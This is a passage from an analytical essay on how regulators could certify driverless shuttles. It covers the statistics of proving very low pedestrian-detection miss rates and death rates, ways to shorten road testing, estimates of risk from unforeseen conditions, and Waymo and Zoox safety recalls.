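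BMW also trains the sensor channels on separate data, which is sensible but may not be enough, given Gottschalk and colleagues' evidence. Dependence is difficult to estimate from rare failures, a limitation stated in the framework. The framework was used to gain approval for a car in slow motorway traffic, which is evidence that manufacturers can divide a target in a narrow ODD. A town street with children, wheelchair users and parked vans has many more possible common causes of failure.

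### What would settle the dispute

Developers could test the independence assumption by publishing how often their sensors miss the same person. If each of the shuttle's two channels misses one pedestrian in 1,000, then 100,000 encounters, or about six weeks of fleet operation, should produce about 100 misses per channel. Both channels would miss the same pedestrian about 25 times if the correlation between their misses were 25%, about once if it were 1%, and probably never if the misses were independent.

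Six weeks of data could therefore rule out a strong correlation, but could not distinguish a correlation of 1% from zero. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Developers could learn more from each encounter by concentrating on conditions where several sensors struggle, as long as they weight the results by how often those conditions occur.

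The shuttle's own logs aren't enough for this, because if both channels miss a pedestrian, the logs won't show that she was there. The makers would need an independent reference, such as roadside cameras or people who label the recordings without seeing the detectors' output.

A second test would check the whole calculation. Before the shuttles start in a new town, their makers could use component data to predict how often the shuttles will brake late for a pedestrian in each type of street and weather. Late braking is much more common than deaths, so the town could compare the prediction with the shuttles' actual record within months. Close agreement in several towns would justify using a miss rate as a certification requirement in similar conditions. If the predictions were repeatedly too low, the authority should keep the limit on the vehicle as a whole and leave the detector's miss rate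 for developers to use as a design aid.

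## Can a very low failure rate be shown before deployment?

Whether a limit applies to the whole shuttle or only to its detector, someone has to show that the true rate is below it. The most direct way is to drive until the absence of accidents becomes convincing. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence, testers choose T so that a fleet exactly at the limit would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

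e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, this is 30 million hours, or 68 years for the 100 shuttles. At 99% confidence, the test would take 105 years. The worked example in ISO 21448 uses only 67% confidence, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. That would cut the test to 25 years, but a fleet with a death rate exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three.

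A safe fleet can also fail the test. One that causes deaths at half the permitted rate would average 1.5 deaths in 30 million hours, so it has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four. The makers can't simply continue the test after a death, because that gives an unsafe fleet a second chance to pass by luck. They can decide in advance to allow one death, but the test then takes 47 million hours, or 108 years.

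### Counting misses instead of deaths

The limit derived earlier for the detector, one missed pedestrian per million conflicts, is much easier to test. By the same arithmetic, the test requires three million conflicts without a miss. The fleet has 876,000 conflicts a year, so this would take about 3.4 years. Directly testing perception's share of the death rate, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would take 137 years.

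This fortyfold reduction comes entirely from the assumption that one miss in 40 kills someone. If the true figure is one in 20, the detector is allowed to miss only half as many people, and the test must be twice as long. The makers may also have to estimate that figure from data, with its own chance of error. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the error probabilities of two combined estimates add up. To be 95% confident overall, the makers could aim for 97.5% confidence in each estimate, which raises the number of encounters needed to 3.7 million.

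The testers also need to know who was there. If they use roadside cameras as a reference, and the cameras overlook half of the people the detector misses because both struggle in the same darkness, then three million encounters without a recorded miss show only that the detector misses fewer than two in a million. The encounters must also be independent. A commuter who crosses at the same stop in the same coat on 200 mornings provides much less evidence than 200 different people would.

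Because all this happens before deployment, each shuttle needs someone on board who can brake. Over 3.4 years, that takes about 1.5 million hours of work.

### Earlier attempts to get round the limit

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, so even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

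Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate, instead of testing the final version from scratch, would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

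They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, which assumes that the programs fail independently, as was assumed for the shuttle's two channels. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what someone with no prior view of a system should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

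t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the shuttles get through their first year without a death, that record supports only even odds that they will get through a second. But the limit allows one death in about 23 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns from fixing bugs in a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, but total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the frequent bugs first, and the remaining ones take longer to appear and each contribute less to the failure rate.

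Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They compared a hypothetical driverless fleet with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All three rows below use 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
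| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is similar to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

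### Giving credit for prior evidence

All these calculations leave out what engineers know before the test begins. The shuttle's makers may have good designs, thorough component tests and experience with similar vehicles. With Bayesian statistics, engineers can include this knowledge in a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and then update it with the test results.

The danger is that the result can depend mostly on the prior. Some statisticians use a standard choice called Jeffreys' prior, which requires only 1.9/r hours without an event, or 44 years for the shuttles. That is a third less driving than with a prior that treats all rates alike, but the reduction reflects no new knowledge about the shuttles. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates alike until there is an accepted method for turning earlier evidence into a prior.

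In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops this kind of reasoning for an expert who is not certain of their claim about a failure probability.

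Suppose the town's assessors believe, with probability θ, that the shuttles cause no more than 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, ten times better than the limit. They make no other claim. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ if they are right and just above 10⁻⁷ if they are wrong, since that is the unacceptable rate that testing is least likely to expose. After T hours without a death, their confidence that the fleet meets the limit is at least

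θ·e^(−10⁻⁸·T) / [θ·e^(−10⁻⁸·T) + (1 − θ)·e^(−10⁻⁷·T)].

To reach 95%, they need the following:

| Belief before the test (θ) | Hours without a death | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 75 |
| 80% | 17 million | 40 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 19 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

With a 50% prior belief that the fleet is safe, the Bayesian calculation requires a longer test than the ordinary 68 years. The ordinary test limits how often an unsafe fleet would pass, while the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this particular fleet is safe.

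To reduce the test driving substantially, the assessors must already be about 90% sure that the fleet is ten times better than it has to be. A good record with earlier products might justify that confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began with no view of it should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. Eight successes would therefore justify 90%, provided that the new shuttle resembles the earlier products. But the makers would also need to know that all eight had met a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and showing this by driving would take 300 million hours for each product.

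The method is more promising for the detector. If assessors can justify 90% confidence that it misses no more than one person in ten million, 830,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show that it meets the limit of one in a million. The fleet would have that many encounters in about 11 months. Component tests can plausibly justify the initial 90% confidence, although the assessors would have to explain why the tests resemble the streets.

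### Ten ways to reduce test driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten road tests, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They judged each method by whether anyone can calculate how much testing it saves, what could make its results invalid, what is still missing before engineers can apply it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

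| Approach | How it could reduce driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the limit on harm | Count dangerous behaviour instead of harm | Steps in the chain may depend on each other |
| Decompose the dangerous behaviour | Count a more frequent precursor, such as a false prediction of a collision | The link between the two may change with the system |
| Use redundancy | Test each channel against a looser limit | Channels may fail from a common cause |
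| Require less certainty | Lower the confidence level or safety margin | The conclusion is weaker |
| Sequential testing | Check results continuously, and carry on after an event | Usually no saving if no event occurs |
| Bayesian statistics | Give credit for earlier evidence | There is no standard way to choose the prior |
| High-yield routes | Drive more where failures are likely | Nobody has shown how to correct for the unusual routes |
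| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolate from near misses | The answer depends on how engineers measure closeness |
| Virtual field tests | Convert old recordings to suit a new vehicle | There is no published way to validate the conversion |
| Scenario-based testing | Test situations instead of accumulating hours | There is no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

They found substantial shortcomings in every approach and concluded that none could fully replace field testing. This conclusion is more credible because the work was funded by Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests. Developers can combine approaches, but they then have to defend the assumptions of each.

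### Simulation, weighted scenarios and near misses

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulation. Ten thousand computers, each simulating one shuttle in real time, would cover 30 million hours in about four months. In a 2011 retrospective on their work, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They argued that the doubt is now whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an answer is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

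The main risk in testing a pedestrian detector by simulation is that the simulated images may leave out whatever confuses the network. Suppose the simulator omits a type of reflection that occurs in one hour in 100,000, and the shuttles cause one death per 100 hours in those conditions. Those deaths alone reach the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and running more simulations will not reveal the problem. Betschinske and colleagues judge that current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not realistic enough to replace road tests completely.

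Scenario weighting uses simulation more selectively. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos of the Dutch research institute TNO describe the method in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*. Engineers estimate from recorded traffic how often each type of situation occurs and simulate the vehicle's response to many variations of it. They multiply each situation's frequency by its expected harm and add up the results. They can then compare the total, expressed for example as deaths per hour, directly with accident statistics.

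The frequencies of rare variations are hard to estimate. TNO's European motorway data contained 6,316 cases of a vehicle cutting in, but only 161 came from Germany. The most common gap at the start of the manoeuvre was 0.85 seconds in Germany and 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands, but the German sample was too small to show whether this difference was real. For the shuttles, a child running out from behind a van in heavy rain might not appear in the recordings.

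Engineers can save more time by simulating difficult cases more often than they occur and giving them less weight in the result, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose that wet dusk accounts for 1% of the shuttle's encounters but half of 10,000 simulated ones. The detector misses 50 of the 5,000 people in wet dusk and nobody in the other 5,000. The estimated miss rate is

0.01 × (50/5,000) + 0.99 × (0/5,000) = 10⁻⁴.

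Even after 5,000 encounters without a miss, the miss rate in ordinary conditions could be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. That would add 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall miss rate, about six times the estimate. Op den Camp and colleagues call it a misconception that testers need only evaluate critical situations, because a scene that is routine for one system can become critical for another.

Extrapolating from near misses needs no simulator. Suppose that in one year the shuttles pass within 2 metres of a pedestrian 1,000 times, within 1.5 metres 100 times and within 1 metre ten times. The number falls tenfold with each half metre closer, so if the pattern continues, the shuttles will pass within half a metre once a year and hit a pedestrian once every ten years. Extreme value analysis extrapolates in this way, using distributions designed for rare events. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies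 of ordinary driving whose collision estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than a conventional test.

Op den Camp and colleagues, by contrast, say that near-miss measures cannot be used to quantify residual risk. The studies count against so general a claim, but the objection is strong for a pedestrian detector. The extrapolation assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. A shuttle that passes a metre from someone has usually detected them but misjudged the gap, whereas a shuttle that never detects someone doesn't brake at all. At the permitted miss rate, undetected pedestrians alone would lead to about 0.44 collisions a year, four times the extrapolated number, and earlier near misses would barely help predict them. The method is therefore better suited to errors of distance and timing than to failures to detect someone.

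### Do the earlier hours count after an update?

Every calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same during the test. If the makers update the detector every three months, each version drives only about 110,000 hours. If no one dies in that time, the test shows only that the death rate is below 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 270 times the limit. Each version also has about 219,000 encounters with pedestrians, enough to show a miss rate no higher than one in 73,000.

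Retraining can change a network's response to people it previously recognised. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. Still, discarding all the earlier evidence after an update seems too strict, since most updates are meant to improve the system. Suppose the town is 95% sure that the original fleet was safe and 99% sure that each update makes it no worse. After ten updates, its confidence that the fleet is still safe could be as low as 85%.

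If the makers keep the raw sensor data from three million encounters, they can run a new detector on all of them without driving another 3.4 years. The result counts as a fresh test if the sensors are unchanged, the streets still look similar and nobody used the recordings to develop the new version. The last condition is hard to meet because developers will want to train the network on the people it missed. The makers could give the recordings to an independent tester who reports only the number of misses, but developers would still gain some information by submitting many versions.

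Replay works less well for the whole vehicle. If new software brakes earlier, the pedestrian may react differently, and the recording can't show this. Betschinske and colleagues note that replacing or moving a sensor can change detection performance, so the complete vehicle needs a new field test.

### What driverless mileage can now show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, the successor company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the pace of 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, the total would have reached about 360 million by early December.

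This is well above the 65 million miles in the RAND table for crashes and the 161 million for injuries. It is also enough for serious injuries, where Waymo's record is far better than its benchmark. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, a reduction of 357. A low rate of harm can therefore be shown for these severities, at least compared with average drivers in the same cities.

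Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to demonstrate that rate, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024, but Waymo drove less than a fifth of its miles in that period.

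The often-quoted figure of 11 billion miles may be far too high, because it assumes a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's vehicles cause 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than the human average. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. A proper comparison would need a death rate for the same streets, because the national rate includes motorways and rural roads.

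The absolute limit in the EU footnote is harder to test. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, 360 million miles is about 24 million hours, which is less than the 30 million needed to show that the limit is met, even if nobody had died. The total also combines different cities and several years of software. Atlanta contributed only 8.6 million miles, which at the overall benchmark rate is too few to show that Waymo has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers there, even if it had none. Outsiders can't do the calculation for most other operators, because there is no national requirement to report mileage and, according to Teoh and colleagues, other companies publish little or none.

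Waymo also gathered this evidence by deploying its vehicles. Kalra and Paddock had expected some uncertainty to remain at launch, and recommended pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence comes in. A town could follow this advice by starting with ten shuttles. Even if their true death rate were ten times the limit, they would cause only about 0.04 deaths in the first year. But a year without a death would show only that the rate was below 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the town would have to use more frequent events, such as late detections and emergency braking, to decide whether to expand.

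## Can the risk from unforeseen conditions be estimated?

A long enough road test covers unforeseen conditions because they occur in it as often as they will in service. A town that can't wait 68 years has to rely on shorter tests, component data and simulation, and needs a separate estimate of the risk from conditions these leave out. One such condition might be a person carrying a disco ball across a shuttle's path, an example that the head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility gave Tech Brew (2026).

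Nobody can list unforeseen conditions in advance, but some engineers argue that they can use a fleet's record to estimate roughly how often new ones will appear. Critics reply that rare conditions are too numerous and varied for the estimate to be useful.

### Kinds seen only once

The statistical method is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it for wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to judge how much of a forest's wildlife they have yet to find. Suppose that the shuttle's engineers record every triggering condition the fleet meets and sort the records into kinds, such as "wet tarmac reflecting shop lights". If kind i turns up independently at a rate of λᵢ per hour, the chance that the fleet hasn't met it after T hours is e^(−λᵢT). The expected rate at which unseen kinds then appear is

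Σ λᵢ·e^(−λᵢT).

The chance of having met kind i exactly once is λᵢT·e^(−λᵢT), so the expected number of kinds met exactly once is T times the same sum. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

rate of new kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / T.

If the shuttles meet 22 kinds of surprise exactly once in their first 438,000 hours, a new kind should appear about every 20,000 hours. The count of 22 could be low by chance, so the true average interval could be as short as 14,000 hours at 95% confidence. The calculation needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each is, so it works even if there are infinitely many, provided that their combined rate is finite.

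The estimate gives a rate of surprises, and the town also needs to know how many of them kill. To keep deaths from new conditions below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the share of first encounters that are fatal must be less than

10⁻⁷ × 20,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

This gives the whole limit to new conditions. If the town reserves only a tenth of the limit for them, the share falls to 1 in 5,000.

The fleet's own record can't establish either share quickly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 first encounters are fatal, the shuttles would need about 1,500 such encounters without a death. At one every 20,000 hours, that would take about 30 million hours, as long as the ordinary road test.

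The method saves time only if the makers can get evidence about the second factor elsewhere. They could ask an independent team to confront a shuttle on a test track with dummies in costumes and postures that its developers have never seen. If 5% of people hit by a shuttle die, as in the earlier example, the shuttle is allowed to hit someone in at most 1 in 25 new situations. About 75 staged surprises without a hit would be evidence that it meets this limit. The main weakness is that the staged surprises may not resemble those on real streets, but the town can at least inspect the team's list and add to it.

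### The heavy tail

Koopman made the opposing case in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Developers often drive a vehicle until something goes wrong, fix the problem and drive on. Koopman argued that this may never make the vehicle acceptably safe if surprises have a "heavy tail", meaning there are very many kinds, each very rare, that together occur often enough to matter.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares training data with a record of a million Powerball tickets. The record would probably contain no prize of a million dollars or more, although those prizes are the reason people play. Severe crashes are similarly too rare to show up in most data, but they dominate the result.

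Two hypothetical towns show how the tail matters. Town A has 147 kinds of condition that make the detector fail, each of which the fleet encounters about three times a year, while Town B has 2,200 kinds, each encountered about once a century. Engineers fix every kind perfectly after its first appearance. By the end of the first year, each fleet can expect to have encountered 22 kinds exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is the same for both towns and, at that point, correct for both.

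| Time in service | Hours between new kinds, town A | Hours between new kinds, town B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 years | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 years | 8 million | 21,000 |
| 10 years | Practically no new kinds | 22,000 |

Suppose one in 100 first encounters with a new condition is fatal. After three years, new conditions in town A cause about 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, far below the permitted 10⁻⁷. In town B, they cause more than four times the permitted rate even after ten years of perfect repairs.

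Koopman's argument therefore explains why the estimated rate may not fall, but it doesn't refute the estimate. The engineers can also get an early indication of which town they are in by counting the kinds seen exactly twice. After a year, town A should have about 33 of these and town B probably none.

A larger fleet would encounter unforeseen conditions sooner. Ten thousand shuttles in places like town B would drive as much in one year as the small fleet would in a century, and would meet about 1,400 of the 2,200 kinds. But at one death per 100 first encounters, these encounters would kill about 14 people that year, while the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows about four deaths.

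This also assumes that every repair works and that no new kinds arise, and Koopman disputes both. He thinks the useful question is whether developers can catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all, and looks to remote assistants to handle the remaining cases. For that to work, a vehicle has to detect when it needs help, and he warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident in those situations.

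Some rare behaviour follows a regular enough pattern to extrapolate. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a formula with one or two parameters describes rare behaviour by both human drivers and automated vehicles. They argue that simulations often produce unrealistic collision rates because they represent this behaviour badly. A better formula should improve simulations of events such as another driver's erratic manoeuvres. But it describes extremes of behaviour that engineers already measure, so it doesn't cover unforeseen objects such as a disco ball.

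### Ways to get a misleading count

The estimate is reliable only if the future resembles the period of observation. If the shuttles' first 438,000 hours all fell between April and September, the 22 kinds contain no information about wet leaves or winter coats. New conditions can also appear, as electric scooters did. If fashion, advertising and new vehicles add ten kinds a year, and the fleet soon meets each one, the makers will face about ten surprises a year however long the fleet has been driving.

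The estimate also depends on how engineers classify their records. If they classify the 22 conditions by exactly what a person wore or carried, they estimate one new kind every 20,000 hours. If they merge the conditions into "unusual clothing" and "unusual objects", no kind has been seen only once, so the estimated rate drops to zero even though conditions on the street are the same. No two camera images are identical, so a sufficiently fine classification makes every encounter new.

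Ideally, two situations would be of the same kind if the network responded to them in the same way, but Ryan and McDermid's objection to human categories also applies here. ISO 21448 lists scenario factors, and *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes this list as a starting point.

Ordinary things in an unfamiliar combination are especially hard to classify. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, give way and then go. If the person is a road worker holding a portable sign, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A list with separate entries for "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" would already cover the objects in both scenes, so neither scene would count as new.

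Some conditions also go unrecorded, because the shuttle's logs omit people whom the detector missed. If the engineers notice only half of all occurrences, the number of very rare kinds of condition seen once is about half what it should be, and so is the estimated rate. Kinds that they never notice don't contribute to the estimate.

Counting vehicles instead of occasions has a similar effect. If seven shuttles have trouble at the same roadworks in one evening, engineers who count vehicles will record that kind of condition seven times, so it won't be among the kinds seen only once. Identical vehicles tend to fail together. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on a power cut that puts out a whole city's traffic lights. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis cope, 20 are still in trouble at the same time.

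### The German project's method

A reliability consultancy used a different calculation in Real Driving Validation, a German research project that ended in June 2025. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025) describes how instrumented cars record scenarios, and how software compares each one with a database of those already known. Every new scenario gets a time stamp. JHP fits these times to the Crow–AMSAA model, which reliability engineers normally use to track how quickly a product's faults are disappearing. In its usual form, the number of kinds found by time t is

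N(t) = a·t^b, and the current rate of new kinds is b·N(t)/t.

If b is less than 1, discoveries are slowing down. Suppose that the shuttles have met 60 kinds after a tenth of a year and 100 after the full year. This gives b ≈ 0.22 and a current rate of

0.22 × 100 / 438,000 ≈ one new kind every 20,000 hours,

the same as the Good–Turing estimate. The engineers need only the dates of first encounters, so they don't have to count repeats. In exchange, they have to assume that the curve has the right shape. Extended to ten years, it predicts a new kind every 120,000 hours or so, whereas the fleet in town B would still meet one every 22,000.

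JHP describes the method as ready for practical use and reports that its project partners had never seen anything like it. But it gives no rate for a real measurement campaign, so there is no result yet to compare with what a fleet later encountered. JHP presents the rate as one contribution to a safety analysis. The rate isn't a complete measure of risk because it doesn't account for how dangerous the new scenarios are.

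The project's perception data show how difficult the matching step could be. JHP analysed a lidar-based detector at three stages of training. Two recordings both counted as inner-city traffic, but the share of reported objects that were real differed significantly between them at the two later stages. For cars, the number of objects present seemed to explain part of the difference. If a database filed both recordings under "city traffic", the second would count as already known, even though the detector performed differently in it.

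### How much of a scenario the tests cover

Coverage measures indicate how much of the variety in conditions that engineers can describe is included in the tests. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, describe a type of scenario by parameters such as another road user's speed and position. They estimate from recorded traffic how likely each value is, then divide the range of values into sections and choose one test value to represent each section.

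For example, if 40% of pedestrians cross at 4–5 km/h, a test at 4.5 km/h covers 40% of that parameter. If the same test also represents 10% of starting positions, and the two parameters are independent, it covers 4% of the scenario. The engineers add up the shares of the scenario that their tests cover and compare the total with a threshold. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest values such as 99.73%.

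A manufacturer could reach full coverage with a handful of tests by letting each one represent an enormous range. Their second criterion prevents this by limiting how much the real values vary around each test value. They then combine the two:

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250r + 10),

where r is larger if the tests are further apart. At r = 0.02, the tests must cover at least 93.3% of the scenario. With extremely fine sampling, the requirement falls to 90%. They chose this formula only to illustrate the idea. They call r a residual risk, but it measures how coarse the testing is, and nobody can convert it into deaths per hour.

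In two scenarios at a junction in a public traffic dataset, the method needed 83% and 76% fewer test cases when it used the recorded distributions than when it treated all values as equally likely, for the same fineness of sampling. The method also lets a town compare how thoroughly two manufacturers have tested.

Even at the 99.73% threshold, about 2,400 of the shuttle fleet's 876,000 yearly conflicts with pedestrians would occur in untested conditions. If the detector missed one person in 2,700 in those conditions, these misses alone would reach the limit of one miss per million conflicts.

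The choice of parameters leaves a larger gap. The junction scenarios varied speed, heading, lateral position and starting time, which suits a test of the planner, but clothing, reflections and light could all matter more to a camera. Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that their criteria address only the risk from dividing known parameters into sections. They also cite a study of perception in which testing with separate values did not provide a sufficient safety argument. Testing can therefore fully cover a scenario and still reveal nothing about the condition that makes the detector fail.

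### School buses, roadworks and floods

Driverless fleets now drive enough miles to show which conditions cause trouble. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its vehicles predict what other road users will do. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 police citations but no collisions. The vehicles had detected the bus and stopped for it, so the error was in prediction and planning.

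Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in October after media reports. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was "high". The school district in Austin, Texas, separately documented 19 incidents, which Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited in an email to Waymo.

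A stopped school bus is a foreseeable condition. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and a count of new kinds of conditions would have listed school buses as familiar long before. But an update caused the vehicles to mishandle a condition they had previously handled. To allow for this, engineers would have to restart the count with each version or repeat tests of all the known kinds, which makes the 20,000-hour estimate much less useful for software that changes every few months.

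Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January. The vehicle stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

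In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had been adequate. Most of the incidents came after the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Koopman's doubts about repairs look well founded here, as does his warning that remote assistants will sometimes make mistakes that the vehicle can't correct.

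Perception did play a part on motorways. Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events: a failure to recognise the roadworks and a planner that prioritised avoiding other hazards. Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days, so an estimate that treated them as independent would be badly wrong.

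Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software and resumed service in late June. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had again entered closed motorway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall that day concerned vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its motorways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

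Waymo learned of another weakness from a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty vehicle on a 40 mph road slowed down but did not stop for flood water, although its perception had detected that the water might be too deep to cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company responded the same day by keeping its vehicles away from places and weather with a raised risk of such floods. This restriction is a reasonable response to a heavy tail, because an operator can narrow the ODD long before it has a proven repair.

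The clearest sign of a sensing problem comes from another company, Zoox, which recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

A driving instructor could have named all of these conditions, which suggests that manufacturers still have a lot to gain from testing familiar situations more thoroughly, especially after updates. But this is weak evidence of how much risk comes from rare, unforeseen conditions, because companies mostly recall vehicles for failures that recur, and an unexpected failure that happens once and hurts nobody rarely becomes public.

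An authority could get better evidence by requiring operators to report each kind of condition with the number and dates of its occurrences. It could then use the Good–Turing estimate to forecast how many new kinds the shuttles will meet. With 22 kinds seen exactly once in a year, they should meet five or six new kinds in the next quarter. If they met 12 or more, the authority would have good reason to think that the streets had changed or that the engineers' categories were wrong, and to stop the fleet from expanding until someone found out which.

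## How the choice of target changes what is certified

An authority that has to approve the shuttle can examine only part of the possible evidence, and its target determines which part. Suppose that the detector misses one wheelchair user in 1,000, and that one conflict in 100 involves a wheelchair user. If half of the people it misses fail to save themselves and 5% of those hit die, as in the earlier example, this weakness kills

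876,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22 people a year.

That is five times the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The authority's chance of finding the weakness before approval depends on what it asks for:

| Target | What the authority asks for | Chance that the evidence contains a failure | Main question left for after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate of deaths | A year of fleet driving and a count of deaths | 20%, if nobody on board intervenes | Who is dying, and why |
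| Careful human driver | 20 staged crossings by a wheelchair user | 2% | Weaknesses that no examiner staged |
| Safety case | The argument and its data, including 12 approaches to wheelchair users | 1%, but the assessor can see that there were only 12 | Whether the assumptions hold on the street |
| Requirement on perception | 3,000 labelled approaches to wheelchair users | 95% | Groups that nobody listed |
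| Restricted ODD | Proof that the shuttle stays inside its ODD | None, because wheelchair users belong there | Whether the streets have changed |

The perception requirement does best in this example only because whoever wrote it thought to include wheelchair users. If the detector missed people carrying mirrors, road driving might be the only listed method that included them. Real certification regimes therefore combine several kinds of evidence, but they differ in which kind can block an approval.

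### Two treaties and two dates

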